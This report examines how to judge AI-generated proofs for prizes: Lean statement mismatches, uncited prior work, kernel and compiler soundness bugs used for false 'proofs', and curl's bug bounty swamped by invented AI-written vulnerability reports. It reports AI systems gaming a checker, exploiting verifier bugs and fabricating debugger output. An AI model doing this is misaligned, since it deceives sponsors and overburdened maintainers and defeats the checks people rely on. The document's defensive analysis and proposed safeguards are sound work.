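Suppose a sponsor had offered a prize for Lech's conjecture and promised to pay for any paper whose Lean code passed. The code would pass because the proof of Corollary 5.4 is valid, and the sponsor would pay for the full conjecture although Lean had verified only a smaller result. The written proof of the full conjecture may still be right, but someone has to read it to find out.

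OpenAI never said the code proved the main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formal proofs were complete. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer believes the same of the release's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a statement that links the study of shapes to higher-dimensional algebra. A statement mismatch can therefore arise without anyone trying to deceive, when readers assume that "comes with Lean code" means "Lean has checked the main result".

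### How hard it is to check a statement

Some mismatches are tiny. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful but would reject any attempted proof. A mathematician who knows Lean would see the mistake at once.

Other statements take far longer to check, because they depend on definitions not yet in Mathlib, the main Lean library. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, needs over 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib contains. The company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 of the more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code.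 Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

That evidence is weaker when the intended result is in doubt. A mistake in a definition can also turn a hard conjecture into an easy theorem, and then the sponsor can't tell from a successful proof whether the definition is right.

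Claimants can make the check easier. For ten results it published in August, OpenAI supplied a file listing twelve main theorems, where each one is in the code, and which axioms it uses. As noze points out, readers checking the translation can compare twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents did the reviewing.

*LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions software that similarly reduces how much a person must check. In a Lean project on Brownian motion, a model of random movement, the main theorem depends on 227 definitions and results, and the software picks out 14 for a person to check. *LeanReviewBench* also describes another mismatch from OpenAI's October release. A paper on hyperbolic obstructions requires a two-dimensional complex, a shape made of triangles, but its Lean version drops the requirement, as OpenAI's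 own notes acknowledge. A theorem proved without one of its assumptions is stronger than the paper needs, but if the dropped condition describes what the author must construct, the formal proof may prove less than the paper needs.

*LeanReviewBench* tests how well AI systems detect such differences. Its reference answers include 87 cases where the statement and the code agree and 110 where they don't. The researchers drew these cases from problems that had come up in real Lean projects, so the high share of mismatches does not show how common mismatches are. GPT-6 Astra drafted the answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, which makes the test less independent of the kind of system it is meant to evaluate.

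### When the paper and the code argue differently

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the written one. In a school-level example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it produced a valid proof with the correct factors, so Lean verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

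This follows from how AI systems usually write formal proofs. The system starts from a written proof, writes Lean code and revises it until Lean accepts it. Nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the written argument. If the written proof contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with a fixed version of its code, by hand and with help from GPT-6 Astra. They work through two differences in detail. One concerns a lemma that bounds the derivatives of a solution by those of the function it is built from. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the original function, and the code uses m + 5:

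paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄

code: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The code's bound is weaker because it requires one more derivative. It comes from a slightly different argument about when an infinite sum converges.

The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be the same. The code's version depends on an extra quantity, related to how sharply the velocity changes in space, and is proved differently. Neither difference undermines the main theorem, since Lean checked that the code's own lemmas prove it. Bastounis and colleagues accept the theorem. They argue that the Lean check cannot establish that the written proof is correct, but they do not allege an error in that proof.

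They also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can therefore resolve every ambiguity, but comparing one particular theorem with its formal version may still be easy.

Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in publications from OpenAI and Axiom Math and in an audit of 29 other AI-assisted proofs. In several cases, the code used a different method from the one in the paper. Cole does not report how many of the 29 had a serious mismatch, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from this account.

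The group has built a system called HumanLean to produce formal proofs that set out their assumptions and cited results, so that people can read them and compare them with the original. It formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Buzzard found main theorems missing in 38 of 290 cases. If HumanLean produced faulty formalisations at that rate, all nine would still be free of faults about 28% of the time.

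Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious, but he was less worried about differences in the argument when the theorem still holds. He also questioned whether adding another AI tool is the solution. A sponsor that only needs to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the written proof once it has checked the formal statement, but one that wants a new method, or an explanation other researchers can build on, also needs someone to check the written proof.

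*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, an auditing tool that reports separately on whether a theorem has a complete proof in Lean and whether its formal statement matches the paper's. A program can decide the first question by following everything the proof depends on. Prize organizers could likewise ask claimants for separate evidence on each point.

### Complaints about uncited work

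The ten results of August drew a different kind of criticism. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described each as solving a long-standing open problem or making substantial progress on one. According to a statement thezvi quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. People then used the model to write the papers, and the model formalised the proofs.

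One result improved the best estimate of how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*) that the proof relied on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, but presented that argument as original. Miller called this research misconduct.

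Another result showed that not every group is "sofic". Groups are the algebraic objects that mathematicians use to study symmetry, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite structures can approximate closely in a certain sense. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and several colleagues found that the key step combined ideas in papers from 2016 and 2019. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to give credit in the paper, and blamed the publicity. The company's announcement had claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, but OpenAI later changed that wording. It told the magazine that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper.

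The unit-distance result had prompted a similar complaint in May. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, a mathematician named Wood said that very similar ideas in the literature had gone uncredited. Wood said it would have been professional malpractice for a human author to know of those results and not cite them.

These cases are less serious for a sponsor than the ten Erdős solutions of October 2025, where the answers were already known and nothing was owed. The August theorems were new, though like most theorems they used earlier ideas, and the dispute was over how much credit the earlier authors deserved. A sponsor could still pay for such a result and share the award, much as the Clay rules allow. But it would first need to know about the earlier work, and if the AI system does not report where its ideas came from, the sponsor has to find out.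 Lean cannot help with this because it checks the steps of an argument, not whether someone else has already published them, as mvidmar observes in *The AI Architect*.

### Four kinds of flawed claim

These cases involve four different faults, and no single check finds all of them.

| Fault | Example | Journal referee | Sponsor's panel | Proof assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | The sign error in OpenAI's October release | Often, with a close reading | Only if it reads the proof in detail | Yes, if the code covers the whole proof |
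| Wrong statement | The easier version of Erdős problem 124 | Sometimes, if the referee knows the problem's history | Yes, if it knows what the sponsor meant | No |
| Incomplete result | Code for Corollary 5.4 offered as proof of Lech's conjecture | Usually in the paper, less often in the code | Yes, if it compares the result with the prize terms | Only if the sponsor fixes the formal statement |
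| Known result | The ten Erdős "solutions" of October 2025 | Often, if the referee is a specialist | Only with a literature search | No |

A proof assistant is most useful for catching wrong steps, the errors that used to take the most work to find in long papers. Machine checking therefore removes much of the effort of verification. If the withdrawn papers had come with complete formal proofs, Lean would have rejected the argument with the sign error before anyone published it.

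A Lean check can distinguish a partial result from a full one only if the sponsor fixes the formal statement in advance. Code for Corollary 5.4 would then fail automatically, but the sponsor becomes responsible for the statement's wording. Aristotle proved the easy version of problem 124 from a formal statement, and Lean correctly accepted the proof. It would be worth paying a few specialists and running several AI systems to look for trivial solutions before the prize opens, while the sponsor can still correct the statement without a dispute.

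Checking whether a result is already known requires a literature search, a task well suited to AI. OpenAI embarrassed itself by presenting GPT-5's ten Erdős answers as discoveries, but the search itself succeeded, because the model found existing solutions that the keeper of the database had missed. A sponsor could run the same kind of search on every claim before asking a specialist to read it. The search would also catch some uncredited ideas, although an idea is harder to recognise than a theorem when it appears in different notation.

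### Limited attention and unreadable proofs

The American computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think more checking would not solve the main problem. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, simplifying and using it. Their 2026 paper applies this argument to OpenAI's October release, which it calls "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They argue that papers now take almost no effort to write but as much attention as before to understand, so a company that publishes hundreds at once turns mathematicians into its unpaid moderators. They also argue that an unreadable proof is not really a proof, because nobody can learn a method from it.

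If we assume that a careful referee needs thirty hours per paper, checking all 722 papers would take 21,660 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work. The model that wrote them spent the equivalent of a few hours on each result.

DeMillo and Lipton suggest a test in which an AI company chooses one important result, submits an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and sends someone who can explain the theorem, defend its definitions and answer questions. The society accepts nearly all reasonable abstracts, and acceptance does not certify that a result is correct. The test would appeal to a sponsor because the claimant has to supply a knowledgeable person, which limits how many claims it can make at once. But a short talk would rarely expose a subtle error, so the test would be better for choosing which claims to examine than for approving them.

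The reply to their argument is that a valid formal proof establishes a correctly stated theorem, even if the proof is unreadable. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is too long for most people to audit, but the statement is short. Reading only the statements of the 290 theorems with Lean code would take one person about four months if each took two hours, which is again an assumption. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its reliability in support of science and civilisation, and a proof can be reliable without being readable.

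This reply is convincing on the question of truth. Lean has already accepted proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Navier–Stokes blow-up and the Riemann hypothesis, contrary to DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Their warning that Lean itself can have bugs is better founded.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would lead. The quick endorsement of the Riemann proof supports this view. Mathematicians accepted a result that none of them had followed because they had come to trust a method of checking. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, also accepts Lean-verified results, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026)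 and does not find a certificate a satisfying substitute for working through the argument.

The 1979 argument still applies in two cases. About 430 papers in the October release have no Lean code, so a person still has to read them to check the proofs. When a paper does have code, someone must still judge whether the formal theorem matches the paper's claim. Kallel and El Louadi argue that every improvement in automation makes that judgement more important and leaves less independent evidence to check it against. Someone who reads only the formal statement has one chance to notice a wrong definition, while referees who read whole proofs had many.

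Prizes avoid part of the attention problem because the sponsor has already decided that the result is worth having. Nobody asked for most of the theorems in OpenAI's release, so readers must work out which ones matter as well as which are right. A sponsor that offers money for any solution from a long list loses some of this advantage. Entrants will submit whatever their systems solve, which is likely to include problems that are loosely worded, that have forgotten solutions, or that interest so few specialists that nobody had seriously tried them.

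## Lean as the judge, and proofs that exploit its bugs

A sponsor with a long list of problems could avoid most of the reading by paying automatically whenever Lean accepts a proof. Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, advises against relying on the ordinary check for this. Its chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category and names proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions as cases that need the strictest procedure.

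### What a sponsor has to trust

A theorem the kernel accepts may not mean what it seems to if the definitions it uses are wrong. Most Lean projects take their definitions from Mathlib, which by Hales's count has over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems. Human experts have reviewed Mathlib, but an AI-written library may give a familiar term a nonstandard definition.

A sponsor must also know which axioms a proof assumes. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three: two statements that imply each other are equal, one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and one can treat equivalent objects as equal. But an author can declare more, including the conjecture to be proved. An author can also leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean records as an extra axiom. Lean warns about a gap in the theorem itself, but the check marks in the editor still appear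 if the gap is in an earlier result that the theorem uses. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* points out that a project can therefore compile while its main theorem remains unproved. The command `#print axioms` reveals both gaps and extra axioms by listing every axiom a theorem uses, directly or indirectly.

In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, one proof-search command could report success while leaving a hidden `sorry` that triggered no warning. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three claimed proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on standard tests depended on this bug. A system that learns by trial and error what Lean will accept can learn to exploit such a bug without anyone planning it.

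A proof depends on Lean's compiler only if it uses native evaluation, which runs a long calculation as compiled code and assumes that the answer is right. Authors use it because the kernel calculates slowly. It requires the sponsor to trust the whole compiler as well as the small kernel, and `#print axioms` shows each use as an additional axiom.

Finally, the machine that runs the check has to be safe. Building a Lean project runs its author's code, which can change what the notation means, add theorems without sending them to the kernel, or tamper with the installed copy of Lean. The software underneath can also have faults. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which a Claude agent ran 105 million tests on a data-compression program that came with Lean proofs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code but found one in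 Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and that the proofs did not cover.

### Comparison tools and second checkers

A program called Comparator, maintained by the organisation that develops Lean, removes many of these risks. The sponsor writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The submitter sends a solution file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, and exports the finished proof as plain data. It then examines this data outside the sandbox, where the submitter's programs cannot run. It accepts the proof only if

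- the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge file exactly
- the proof uses no axioms beyond those the sponsor permits
- the kernel accepts every step.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, already uses this method of judging, so it is the closest existing precedent for a formal-proof prize. Each attempt uses two isolated environments with no network access. The AI model has full control of one, and Comparator checks the result in the other with a clean copy of Lean. The organisers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox. In a discussion of such tools that specifically considered AI-generated proofs and proof bounties, the researcher Jason Rute (2025) argued that Lean's developers should treat a failure to catch a mismatch as seriously as a kernel bug.

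To guard against a kernel bug, a sponsor can run a second checker, written independently from scratch. The best-known one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Comparator's strictest setting runs several checkers and requires all of them to accept the proof. Extra checkers help only to the extent that their bugs differ. One alternative checker, lean4lean, copied the official kernel's treatment of certain definitions, including a bug.

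Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is sound. The proof addresses a remaining worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent, in which case every correct checker would accept false theorems.

### Two false proofs from 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when even, or triple it and add one when odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept an invalid proof, and used the bug to prove "False". Every other statement follows from "False", so the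 same bug could have won any prize on a sponsor's list.

De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel had skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition, so a meaningless expression there could go undetected. The developers proposed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report and released a corrected version the same day.

The usual audit, `#print axioms`, would have missed this fault because the proof of "False" reproduced in Lean's regression test, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, uses no axioms. Comparator also failed to stop the exploit when it relied on Lean's kernel alone, according to the release notes in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

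A second checker would have helped only if it was up to date. nanoda performed the missing check, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda because the hidden expression exploited a separate bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that second bug, and a fix was available a week before the report on Lean's kernel. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. A sponsor should assume that submitters will try to fool several checkers on purpose. They can find out which checkers the sponsor runs, look for a bug in each, and build one proof that exploits them all.

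The other false proof exploited the compiler. In September the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, based on a fault it had found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole original text. Lean could therefore prove that the same piece was both empty and not empty, and any statement, including Fermat's Last Theorem, follows from that contradiction.

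Volunteers and developers fixed the memory-safety part of the problem about three hours after the report and the remaining disagreement five days after it. Even before then, a sponsor who checked a proof's axioms would have been safe. `#print axioms` showed a fourth axiom, which native evaluation adds, and Comparator rejects any proof with an axiom the sponsor has not permitted.

Even a reliable kernel cannot protect a sponsor who has written the wrong statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, demonstrated this with the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up to the even number, a deliberately misleading version required a difference to be zero. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers gives 0 whenever the result would be negative,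 so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six kernel checks in an online version of Comparator accepted the proof.

The table compares what each check would do, if the sponsor permits only the three standard axioms.

| Submission | `#print axioms` | Comparator with Lean's kernel only | Comparator with an up-to-date nanoda as well |
|---|---|---|---|
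| Proof with a gap in an earlier result | Shows the gap | Rejects | Rejects |
| Fermat "proof" through compiled code | Shows a fourth axiom | Rejects | Rejects |
| Collatz "disproof", before the kernel fix | Shows nothing wrong | Accepts | Rejects |
| Misworded Goldbach conjecture | Shows nothing wrong | Accepts | Accepts |

### Buzzard's four tests on very large proofs

Kevin Buzzard's November post on Xena lists four questions to ask before believing that AI-generated Lean code proves a theorem. Does the formal statement match the one in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does the proof pass an independent check by the kernel? *ProofVMM* (2026), a paper on auditing Lean projects, calls these the consensus criteria. The 38 papers whose code omits the main theorem show why the first question comes before the others.

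Even compiling the code can be difficult. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard ran the code in a sandbox, in case it did something harmful, and quickly ran out of memory. The company then lent Buzzard a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which was enough. A sponsor who pays for formal proofs needs either access to such machines or a limit on the size of submissions.

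The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even larger, yet volunteers applied all four tests to it within about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own version of the hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

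The hardest test was easy to pass in this case because Mathlib already contained the statement and experts had vetted it. It would be much harder to pass for the classification of finite simple groups, which would involve thousands of lines of unchecked definitions. A sponsor can avoid the work of checking new definitions by choosing problems that take only a few lines to state using Mathlib's existing ones.

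*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the checks in detail, which gives an idea of how much computing they need. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took a little over three minutes on 64. If a sponsor received a thousand proofs of this size, nanoda would need about 19 days to check them on one such machine, and con-leche just over two. Most proofs are far smaller, so checking even a flood of submissions would be practical. The sponsor would also have to build the submissions before exporting them, which takes longer.

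Sutherland's record also shows how a badly written rule could reject a correct proof. A sponsor who required acceptance by every checker packaged with Lean 4.36.0 would have refused to pay for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The packaged con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. The packaged lean4lean could not read files from the older version of Lean that Alpöge had used. A newer con-leche and a matching lean4lean both accepted the proof, although lean4lean first hit its step limit on five of the 175,187 modules.

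### How well Lean stands up to attack

DeMillo and Lipton take what Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs" as evidence that automatic checking only shifts mathematicians' trust from the proof to complicated software. AI systems are good at finding faults in software. DeMillo and Lipton add that the volume of generated proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected.

The first part of this argument is sound. On 22 July, a few days before the Collatz incident, Lean's developers released a fix for another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes three more soundness issues that AI testing had uncovered by mid-September. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that OpenAI found these three, and that one of its agents used one of them to prove "False" in two different ways.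 After the Collatz incident, de Moura said "this is going to keep happening" (quoted by the security site Openwall, 2026).

The point about volume is weaker for kernel bugs than for errors in written proofs. Readers have to find the mistakes in a thousand flawed papers one at a time. But if a thousand formal proofs exploit the same kernel bug, one person who finds it can expose them all, because the repaired kernel will reject every one when it rechecks them. More such submissions also give people more chances to notice the bug. This protects a sponsor only if the sponsor has kept the proofs and not yet paid.

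*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a $256 bet between Max, a formal-methods researcher, and Thomas, who reviews Lean code at the Mathlib Initiative. Max bets that a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. For Max to win, the proof must pass Comparator and hold up for at least 48 hours while at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it. The flaw can be a bug or a subtly wrong statement.

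Max expects companies to train AI systems heavily on Lean, and such training regularly produces systems that cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the community will spot the exploits quickly. Even if the source code contains tricks, the exported proof is inert data that experts can examine in many ways. Exploits tend to break when someone examines them in an unusual way. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof causes an error when someone writes it out as ordinary Lean code. Thomas worries most about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

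Both could be right about Lean and a sponsor could still be safe, because the sponsor can wait much longer than 48 hours before paying. The developers' repair times are reassuring for the same reason, but they come from cases where researchers published or reported what they had found. The Collatz proof was a publicity stunt for Kumar's company, and its claim was bound to attract suspicion. Someone trying to win money would keep the bug secret, choose a conjecture that most experts believe, and hide the exploit in millions of lines.

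A single unknown kernel bug can also put every prize at risk. If a sponsor offers fifty automatic prizes of $20,000, a submitter could use the bug to get invalid proofs of all fifty theorems accepted in an afternoon and collect $1 million. AI agents have attacked other scoring systems without any such reward. Immediate payment is therefore a bad idea, even though Lean checks long proofs more reliably than any panel.

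### A draft rule for a formal-proof prize

The following rule keeps the automatic check but gives people time to find a fault in it. The periods and sums are suggestions.

1. Before the contest, the sponsor publishes a challenge file with the formal statement and any definitions that Mathlib lacks. At least two people who know both the mathematics and Lean test the statement on known cases, and several AI systems search for trivial proofs and disproofs. After 60 days of public comment the sponsor fixes the wording.
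2. Proofs may use only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out gaps and native evaluation.
3. The sponsor names the exact versions of Lean, Mathlib, Comparator and the checkers, and sets limits on memory and running time.
4. The sponsor builds each submission on an isolated machine with no network access. Comparator must accept it using Lean's kernel and at least two checkers with separately written code. If a checker declines to answer or reaches a limit, the sponsor treats the result as undecided and tries a newer version or a higher limit.
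5. The earliest submission to pass becomes the provisional winner, and the sponsor publishes its source code and exported proof immediately.
6. After 90 days the sponsor checks the same exported proof with the newest version of every checker, and pays if they all accept it.
7. A submission that depends on a fault in Lean, Comparator, a checker or the sandbox wins nothing. If the fault is in the sponsor's own statement, the first valid proof earns a tenth of the prize and the sponsor reissues the problem with corrected wording.

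The first clause puts most of the human work at the start. If the two reviewers spend 40 hours each, the audit takes 80 hours however many submissions the sponsor later receives. Testing the misworded Goldbach statement on the number 20 would have revealed the mistake before anyone could claim money for it.

Clauses 3 and 6 are deliberately in tension. Fixed versions let entrants test their proofs under the same conditions as the sponsor and prevent later Mathlib changes from altering the statement. But a sponsor who kept using the early July versions would have accepted the Collatz proof indefinitely. Rechecking with current software solves this, and the exported file makes rechecking practical because nobody needs to rebuild the project. The sponsor may have to ask a checker's developers to support an older file, as happened in effect with con-leche.

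The 90-day wait is a judgement based on little evidence. Gopinathan needed three days to explain the Collatz proof, and Lean's developers issued three releases with soundness fixes in the 54 days from 22 July to 14 September. At that rate, a 90-day wait would cover several rounds of repairs, but it would not reliably catch a fault that nobody is looking for. The compiler fault behind the Fermat "proof" affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Immediate publication therefore matters, because it gives experts the suspicious proof to study. A sponsor with a larger fund at risk could wait longer.

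The computer scientist Lance Fortnow observed in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that researchers now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form others can follow. Paying for the first accepted file would also encourage this. A sponsor who wants an explanation could hold back part of the money until the winner provides one, although a person would have to judge it.

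The last clause treats software faults differently from mistakes in the sponsor's published statement. An entrant who exploits a software fault has not proved anything, but one who proves a flawed statement has done what the sponsor asked. Paying nothing for that proof would discourage serious entrants, who could lose months of work to the sponsor's mistake. Paying the full prize would reward people for finding mistakes and not reporting them during the comment period. A tenth of the prize is enough to avoid most disputes, and the sponsor keeps the rest for a proof of the theorem it intended.

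## curl: a bug bounty before and after the money was removed

No program can check a security report the way Lean checks a proof. A researcher can supply code that makes software crash, but a person still has to decide whether an attacker could use the fault to harm anyone. If not, the fault is an ordinary bug rather than a vulnerability, and it normally earns no bounty, though the developers may want to fix it.

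The curl project, whose confirmed rate fell so low in 2025, has made this decision more than a thousand times. Its data-transfer software has perhaps 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. The project paid for vulnerabilities until January 2026, then stopped paying but kept accepting reports. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, published figures from before and after the change.

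### The paid years

curl opened its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that collects security reports for companies and software projects. In later years the money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a shared fund for open-source software. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, gives the rewards as $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

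Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000 before it closed. That is about $1,150 per vulnerability. Before 2025, more than 15% of reports were real.

Checking the reports may well have cost more than the rewards. In September 2025, curl had seven experienced maintainers assessing three or four reports a week, and it had received almost 600 reports in total. Each assessment took from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). If we assume an average of four person-hours per report, 600 reports took 2,400 hours. At any wage above $42 an hour, that time would have cost more than the project paid out in rewards.

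Some of the reports were always junk. By the start of 2024 Stenberg had counted 415 reports, of which 64 described vulnerabilities, 77 described ordinary bugs or something similar, and the other two thirds described neither. But people hoping for easy money mostly just searched the code for suspicious patterns, and the maintainers could quickly recognise and reject their reports.

### Invented vulnerabilities

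In 2025 the confirmed rate fell below 5%, as people sent in AI-written reports that looked like careful work. One from May 2025 described a new attack through the web protocol HTTP/3, and included a test setup and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting running programs. The report centred on a function that did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg told an audience at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, that checking it had wasted far too much time.

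The reports also grew longer. In one week at the end of December, curl received nine reports, and only one was real. The longest was 736 lines, according to Stenberg's email newsletter, *Daniel's week*, of 27 December 2025.

Stenberg tried several ways to keep invented reports out. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Bans achieved little because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule deterred some people, though not enough. HackerOne also lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project rejects a report as baseless, but neither this nor the platform's other settings kept the junk out. Reporters could escape ridicule and low scores, like bans, by opening a new account. Stenberg also considered charging an entry fee but decided against it.

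A successful ban on AI would have kept out useful work too, because good AI-assisted reports were arriving before the rewards ended. In October 2025 the maintainers finished reviewing 809 possible faults that two companies, ZeroPath and AISLE, had found with AI tools. About 15% of them, or roughly 120, were worth fixing, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025. The 13 December issue reported that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

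### The rewards end

curl stopped paying on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project wrote that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems. It also stopped helping researchers to get money for curl flaws from anyone else.

Figures from HackerOne complicate this explanation. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or fallen slightly. Since those projects also offered money, something else must have drawn people to curl. Its fame is one possibility. Stenberg left the question open, though he still suspected that money was a big part of the cause.

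The first results were hard to interpret because curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts its code, when it ended the bounty. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg posted on 4 February 2026 that ending the bounty might not make much difference. The number of reports had gone down by 12 February, when Stenberg wondered in *Daniel's week* whether the change of platform had caused a temporary lull. He also mentioned that invented reports had already reached the new inbox.

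GitHub turned out to be a poor place to handle security reports. It emailed whole reports to the team, which risked leaking flaws before anyone had fixed them. It also gave curl no way to publish rejected reports or label the invented ones. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake and announced a return to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

### Quality recovers without the money

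Reports improved after the return to HackerOne, even though people had sent most of the invented reports there. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025 and that 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the AI reports began. Far more of the rest now identified ordinary bugs. Almost every reporter used AI, but invented reports had stopped being a problem.

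The number of reports and the share confirmed both rose, so the number of confirmed vulnerabilities grew much faster than either. At 3.5 reports a week and a 5% confirmation rate, curl would confirm about nine vulnerabilities a year. By mid-April, a report was arriving every 20 hours on average, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 April 2026. At that pace and a 15.5% confirmation rate, curl would confirm about 68 a year.

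When somebody on social media asked what curl had done in March to improve the reports, Stenberg replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll of his followers, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they were also getting more reports of better quality. Ruby was among them, although its reports had not surged in 2025. The poll is weak evidence about how large the change was, but curl's decision to stop paying cannot explain better reports at Firefox.

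### Too many real flaws

On one Thursday in May, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 May 2026. Three days before, Stenberg had announced that Anthropic's model Mythos had found a single vulnerability in curl. AISLE credits that post with setting off a wave of research. AISLE sells a competing tool and has an interest in that explanation, but the timing fits. AISLE's explanation also suggests a motive unrelated to rewards, because a company can advertise its tool by finding vulnerabilities that a famous model missed.

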